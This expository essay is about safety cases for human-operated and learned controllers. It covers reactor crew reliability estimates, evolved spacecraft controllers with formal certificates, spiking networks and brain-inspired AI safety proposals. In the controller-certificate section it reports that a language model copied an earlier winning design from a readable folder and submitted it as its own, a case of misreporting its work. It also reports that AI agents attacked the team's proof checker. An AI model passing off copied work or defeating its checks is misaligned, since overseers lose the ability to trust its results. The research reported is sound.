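Suppose crews take 15 minutes on average to complete a task and have 25 minutes available, and their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five minutes. Then *P*ₜ is about 2.3%. With the same average but a standard deviation of three minutes, *P*ₜ would be about 0.04%, more than fifty times smaller. If *P*꜀ is 1%, the total is about 3.3% in the first case and 1% in the second. The second Lion Air crew's difficulty would count mostly toward *P*꜀, which a longer assumed delay would not reduce.

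### Fourteen crews in a simulator

An international project at the Halden research centre in Norway tested THERP and other methods, but not IDHEAS, which came later. Teams of analysts predicted how crews would perform, and the organisers compared the predictions with how 14 licensed crews behaved in a reactor simulator.

In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to find and isolate the leak. One of the 14 crews failed to do so within 20 minutes. In a harder version, a second fault hid the leak and the usual radiation alarms were missing. Seven of the 14 crews failed this version, although they had 25 minutes.

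THERP's basic estimate of the chance that operators fail to diagnose a problem within 20 to 30 minutes is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The comparison is not entirely fair, because analysts would subtract the time needed to carry out the actions and adjust for the missing alarms, but it shows how much the estimate depends on those adjustments. The methods' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. In a later American study, teams using the same method also reached different results.

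Simulator crews can show analysts which situations are difficult and why, but they are much less able to confirm a small failure probability. If all 14 crews had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crews without a failure, more than any country could spare for one scenario.

### An entry that somebody could use

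The method behind the 59 reactor calculations is a practical way to test the crew's delay in collision avoidance. Engineers could choose 59 airline crews at random, give each an unexpected advisory and record the slowest response. They would then have 95% confidence that at least 95% of crews would respond within that time in the same conditions. Each crew could be tested only once, because after the first advisory it would expect another.

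If the slowest crew took 11 seconds, the assumptions log might change like this:

| Field | Old entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 seconds | At least 95% of crews respond within 11 seconds |
| Population | Pilots | Airline crews with varied experience, from the countries where the aircraft will fly |
| Task | Respond to an advisory | Begin an unexpected first climb, with the other alerts that could sound at the time |
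| Wrong responses | Not considered | Recorded separately, with the reason for each |
| Margin | 2.4 seconds | Alert at least 28.6 seconds before the crossing, plus an allowance for gentle climbs |
| Review | None | After any change to the display, the training or the controller |

The new entry leaves out up to one crew in 20, so it can support only a modest claim. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and 5% of crews do not recover, the aircraft would crash from this cause alone about once in 2 million hours, which is 500 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Adding a second sensor could close that gap much more easily than gathering better evidence about pilots.

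For a learned controller, the last row of the table is the most demanding. After retraining, the network might issue advisories at different times or reverse them more often, and pilots who trust it less may wait before following them. The 11 seconds would then describe how crews responded to the old network, and engineers would need to observe a new group of crews using the retrained one.

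## Taking a controller's parameters from brains or evolution

Safety cases use human reaction times because people work in cockpits and control rooms. Some researchers want to use biology differently, by taking the controller's own parameters from brains or evolution. A drone's neural network might copy how quickly signals fade in nerve cells, or simulated mutation and selection might set how hard a spacecraft fires its thrusters.

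Engineers can treat a parameter value taken from brains or evolution as a suggestion and check the resulting controller as they would any other. Or they can offer the value's origin as evidence that the controller is safe, on the grounds that the value has worked in animals for millions of years. An argument based on checking the controller would still hold if somebody had made the value up, but one based on the value's origin would not.

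### Breeding a controller with its certificate

An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate controllers, each of them a list of numbers. Software scores the candidates, keeps the best, makes altered copies of them and repeats. Suppose a spacecraft's controller has only one number, *k*, the fraction of the remaining distance that it tries to remove each second. With *k* = 0.1, the spacecraft approaches slowly. With *k* = 2.5, it overshoots and ends each second further away than it started. A search can find that 0.9 works better than either without using any theory of spaceflight. But if the scores come from simulations, they cover only the simulated situations.

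Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, searched for controllers and their proofs together. Each candidate contains a controller and a certificate, in this case a function *V* that measures how far the spacecraft is from its goal, in both position and speed. If software can show that every time step shrinks *V*,

*V*(next state) ≤ *ρV*(state), with *ρ* < 1,

then the spacecraft must arrive from any starting point that the certificate covers. In a typical result *ρ* was 0.772. After 38 steps, *V* is then at most 0.772³⁸ of its starting value, or about one 19,000th.

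For one of the team's problems, docking, a candidate consists of 24 numbers, and the search works like this:

1. Random mutation or a language model proposes new versions of the surviving candidates.
2. Software checks each certificate using exact fractions, so that rounding can't turn a failure into a pass. This takes milliseconds.
3. Candidates with valid certificates rank ahead of the others, and those with the strongest guarantees survive.
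4. The search returns its best certified candidate. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verifies the best designs independently.

The language model takes part only in the design. The finished spacecraft would carry a short formula that engineers can read.

The team tried this on three problems. In docking, a spacecraft starts a little over a metre from its target and has to get within 2 centimetres, moving at no more than 2 centimetres a second, under a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. In pursuit, it has to stay close to a target that is trying to escape with limited thrust. In attitude control, it has to turn to face the right way. For attitude control, the search used ordinary rounded arithmetic, so the team rechecked all 158 final designs with exact arithmetic, and all of them passed.

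These are the median guarantees from about 20 runs of each method:

| Problem | What the certificate guarantees | Best language model | Best classical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | Seconds until the spacecraft is within tolerance | 38 | 40 |
| Pursuit | Eventual distance from the target | 2.857 cm | 2.862 cm |
| Attitude | Largest starting error it can correct from rest | 116° | 105° |

On docking and pursuit, the best language models easily beat the standard classical methods. Most of that lead disappeared when Jain and colleagues let a classical method optimise the certificate as well as the controller. On attitude control, a hand-tuned controller covered 127°, more than either median in the table. These results give little evidence that evolution or language models are especially good at finding safe controllers. The choice of certificate, however, made a large difference. In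 one pursuit design, replacing the evolved certificate with a textbook one increased the guaranteed distance from about 3 centimetres to 4.5 with the same controller.

### Certifying during the search or afterwards

The most important result for assurance came from an experiment without a language model. Jain and colleagues ran two versions of a random-mutation search on the docking problem, 20 times each. Both versions scored candidates by their cost in simulation, but one also reserved half of the places among the survivors for certified candidates.

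The search produced 515 certified designs among 10,120 new ones with that rule, including some in every run, and none among the same number without it. Many of the uncertified controllers looked good in simulation, so the team looked for a new certificate for each of the 9,399 that passed a basic stability test, and found two.

The other 9,397 controllers are not necessarily unsafe, because a different kind of certificate might exist for some of them. But a company that designs a controller first and then asks its safety team for a proof could end up in the same position. The simulated cost does not reward provability, so the search drifts away from controllers that anyone can prove things about. That explanation probably applies to other systems, although the ratio of 515 to zero may not, because the experiment covers only one problem, one form of certificate and one way of mutating designs.

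### One second of thrust

The docking and pursuit certificates all depended on a simplified model of motion that advances one second at a time. In that model, firing a thruster for a second changes the spacecraft's speed at the end of the second, but does not move the spacecraft until the next one. A real thruster accelerating the craft at 0.2 metres per second squared would move it

½ × 0.2 × 1² = 0.1 metres

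in that time, over three times the distance that the best pursuit designs guaranteed.

When Jain and colleagues rechecked 24 docking and pursuit designs with a model that includes this movement, all of them kept a certificate of some kind, but the ranking of the pursuit designs no longer held. The guaranteed distance grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs where it had been smallest, and by a factor of at most 1.55 for the other six. In a simulated chase, the six designs that had ranked best let the target get 2.9 to 4.3 centimetres away, while the others kept it within 2.4 centimetres. The search had probably fitted the best-ranked designs to an error in the earlier model, much as a network trained on five-second pilots learns to alert as late as those pilots allow.

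Other assumptions would need their own entries in the log. The docking certificates tolerate a position error of only about half a millimetre to a millimetre, depending on the design. With thrust limited to 0.2 metres per second squared, 11 of the 12 docking designs the team examined kept a certificate. When the team halved the strength of one thruster, only 1 of 20 designs from one of the best-performing language models kept a certificate.

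None of these checks depends on where a design came from, and an incident during the project shows why they shouldn't. In a pilot run, a language model found an earlier winning design in a folder it could read and submitted it as its own. The team excluded the run because it was no evidence of how well the model could search, but the copied design was exactly as good a controller as before.

If it doesn't matter where a controller's parameters came from, the safety case depends heavily on the checker. Jain and colleagues had AI agents attack their own checks. The attacks exposed an audit that would accept a proof of a false statement, so they replaced the audit. A safety case for an evolved controller would need evidence about the checker as well as the controller.

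### Borrowing a time constant from nerve cells

Spiking neural networks imitate brains more closely than ordinary neural networks do. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total of the pulses it receives, which gradually leaks away, and sends out a pulse if the total reaches a threshold. A designer has to choose how fast the total leaks, and could take the figure from biology, where a time constant of about 20 milliseconds is typical of nerve cells in the cortex.

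Suppose this neuron sits in a drone whose height sensor sends a pulse ten times a second. By the time the next pulse arrives, the share of the last one that remains is

e^(−100/20) ≈ 0.7%.

The neuron retains almost nothing of the first reading when the second arrives, so it can't detect two low readings in a row. With a time constant of 200 milliseconds, about 61% would remain. The 20-millisecond value is accurate for a brain, where a neuron may receive thousands of pulses a second, but it is wrong for this drone, and further research on nerve cells would not reveal the mismatch.

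Engineers can formally check some properties of such networks. *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers translated small spiking circuits into mathematical models and specified properties for software to check, such as whether a neuron keeps firing steadily. The main obstacle is that the number of possible states grows exponentially with network size. If each neuron's total can take ten values, three neurons have a thousand combinations and thirty have 10³⁰. The checks also cover only the network. To show that the drone stays above its minimum height, engineers would need a closed-loop proof that includes the drone's motion, the wind and the sensor.

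### The brain as a model for safe AI

Other researchers hope to make AI systems safe by borrowing from the brain. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) note in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they also cope with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely, and cooperate. If those abilities come from the brain's structure and ways of learning, engineers might be able to transfer them to AI systems.

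The roadmap assesses eight ways to do this. Three of them show how much each would need from neuroscience:

| Proposal | What engineers would need to know | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate a human brain in detail | The wiring of about 86 billion neurons, plus the strength of each connection and how it changes with learning | A complete wiring diagram for the adult fruit fly; an estimated $20–59 trillion for a human one by electron microscopy |
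| Infer what the brain rewards | Each innate reward, its strength, and how it changes with need, age and company | Partial results in songbirds, fruit flies and mice |
| Retrace evolution during training | Which stages produced social behaviour, and in what order | A proposed sequence from movement to cooperation and tool use |

Mineault and colleagues think newer optical methods could bring the cost of a wiring diagram of the human brain below $1 billion within ten years. But a wiring diagram mostly leaves out how strong the connections are, which in some cases matters more than the connections themselves.

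The plan to retrace evolution contains the most direct argument about safety. Its supporters would train AI systems on a series of tasks that follows the history of animal life, using machine learning's usual gradient methods instead of mutation and selection. They expect the resulting systems to share basic social behaviour with humans, and call this "AI domestication". They argue that dogs learned to read human signals because dogs and humans already had similar brain circuits for social life.

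A calculation in the roadmap supports training in stages. Finding one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no choices could take 2²⁰ attempts, about a million. If a teacher supplies four intermediate goals, the search splits into five stages of four choices each and takes at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 attempts. This is a good argument that training could be faster, provided the intermediate goals lie on the way to the right solution, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the final solution is safe.

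### Byrnes and the innate drives

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes how AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts out knowing almost nothing. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution has built in. It sends the learning subsystem rewards that determine what the animal learns to want. A squirrel and a human may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts.

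According to *New version of Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, which announces the revised edition of Byrnes's series of posts, all human desires, even for compassion or justice, trace back to these rewards. Byrnes therefore suggests that researchers work out the circuits behind human social instincts, remove the unpleasant ones and build the rest into AI systems. They would need to know each circuit's exact inputs and outputs, and how its rewards combine with years of experience to produce moral behaviour.

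That knowledge is scarce. In the concluding post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards but "practically none" that directly address what the rewards are. Byrnes has since published sketches of the circuits for sympathy and for wanting approval. But he knows of no careful independent review of his claims about the brain, and says that if they are wrong, readers should throw out the whole series.

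Byrnes also opposes research into the details of how the brain learns, because it could let people build brain-like AI before they know how to make it safe. The detailed simulation of a human brain that the roadmap discusses would require much of that research, so the two programmes conflict over which measurements anyone should make.

### From cooperative humans to a safe controller

Neither proposal is a safety case, but a company could try to turn one into a premise for a safety case. For a reactor controller with human-like drives, the argument might run:

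1. Evolution gave people drives that make them cooperate and avoid harming each other.
2. Those drives come from particular circuits that researchers can identify.
3. A controller with equivalent circuits will behave in the same way.
4. A controller that behaves in this way will keep the reactor safe.

Each step has serious defeaters.

The survival of the human species is poor evidence for the first step. Anyone who asks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whether its drives were safe or it was lucky, so its survival counts for almost nothing by Rushby's measure of the weight of evidence. Everyday cooperation is better evidence, because people could have observed much more violence than they do. Evidence from dogs also has a survivorship problem, because today's dogs descend from the animals that people chose to keep, and the ones that bit their owners left fewer descendants.

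The second step is difficult because of measurement. Researchers often try to infer what a brain is optimising by training artificial networks on different tasks and seeing which network best predicts brain activity. Mineault and colleagues describe a study of people who spoke only English listening to podcasts. A network trained to predict the next word matched their brain activity well, but one trained to translate German into English did equally well, though the listeners were obviously not translating German. Scores on a standard set of comparisons between vision networks and brains had also barely improved in six years.

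Inferring drives from behaviour has the same weakness. An operator who always keeps a reactor well below its temperature limit may care about the people living nearby, want the supervisor's approval or fear dismissal. These motives produce the same behaviour while someone is watching, but may produce different behaviour when nobody is.

Even a correctly identified drive may leave out the number an engineer needs. The roadmap suggests that an AI whose drives fade as it satisfies them would not turn the whole world into paperclips, as in a well-known thought experiment about an AI with a single goal. In the simplest version, the reward for one more unit, when the system already has *x*, is

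*r* = *b*(*s* − *x*),

which falls to zero at *s*. Thirst works roughly like this. But the amount of water that satisfies a person is no guide to the right number of paperclips, or to how far a controller should raise a reactor's power. Somebody has to choose *s*, so it becomes a setting like any other. And some drives never fade completely. People go on enjoying food when they have had enough, and Mineault and colleagues cite a suggestion that the brain treats money in the same way. An engineer who copied that drive would get no upper limit at all.

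The third step assumes that the controller's circumstances don't matter. Human drives developed in small groups whose members were about equally strong, remembered each other's behaviour and could retaliate. A controller in a reactor has no such group. People also differ. Byrnes points out that some people understand ethics but aren't moved by it, and the roadmap notes that even identical twins can have very different lives.

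Copying one person's drives makes the variation between people more dangerous. Suppose one person in a hundred has drives that would make them dangerous in charge of a reactor. Among 10,000 human operators, about 100 would be dangerous, and colleagues and supervisors would stop many of them. A company that copied one person's drives into 10,000 controllers would run a 1% risk that all of them were dangerous at once.

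The fourth step is flawed because good intentions don't guarantee competence. The operators at Three Mile Island had human brains and wanted to protect the plant, but they mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

### Copying everything or choosing parts

Supporters of these programmes have good replies to some of these objections. Mineault and colleagues do not claim that humans are safe. They mention war, prejudice and how easily people are manipulated, and they propose copying only the useful properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

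Copying only the desirable human drives avoids copying human flaws, but it also gives up most of the evidence. Evolution tested whole animals, not human sympathy without anger and ambition, so an edited set of drives has no track record. Byrnes accepts this. He argues that people could predict an AI's behaviour from their experience of humans if it were within the human range in every respect, but he doesn't expect that, since an AI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its designers would instead need a detailed theory of how drives and experience produce moral behaviour, which nobody has. If they had such a theory, their safety case could rest on it and the tests behind it, and the drives' human origin would add little.

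Byrnes argues more convincingly that a system can be both kind and intelligent, because some people are, while nature offers no comparable example of a powerful AI whose goals its designers control directly. That is a fair reason to fund research on social instincts. But it can't support a safety case for a particular controller, which has to show that this controller is safe and not only that a safe one can exist.

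The reply most useful to engineers is that a brain-inspired controller might fail in more familiar ways, which would make it easier for people to supervise. Mineault and colleagues give the example of image software that labels a cow as a camel because the cow is standing on sand. No person would make that mistake, so a human supervisor would not think to watch for it. Engineers can test a brain-inspired detector by giving it and an ordinary one the same unusual scenes and comparing the number and kinds of errors. A good result would belong in the safety case, and it would be equally good evidence if the designers had found the same network by accident. Resemblance to humans is not enough by itself, because familiar mistakes can also kill people, as they did at Überlingen.

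### What a regulator would ask

Regulators could assess an argument from evolution under existing rules. The FAA's condition for citing experience with similar systems would be hard to meet, because a reactor controller differs from a human being in design, use and environment. Measurements of a drive in mice or songbirds would also be far from meeting the British nuclear principles on the validity of data.

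Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise a related objection to recent safety cases for the most capable AI models. Many of these cases focus on the decision to release a finished model, and conclude that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they point out, the argument for safety rests on careful engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of it. An appeal to evolution would also leave out the engineers' decisions, because it would describe only what happened before development began.

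The outline safety cases that Feakins and colleagues discuss also rest on other kinds of premise. One relies on the model being unable to help with serious cyberattacks, and another on the measures its developers use to control it. Evaluators can test both premises on the model itself.

Regulators have long experience with controllers that evolution produced, because pilots and reactor operators have complete human brains, including all the social instincts that Byrnes hopes to copy. Regulators license each person individually after training, examinations and medical checks, and require further tests for as long as the person does the job.
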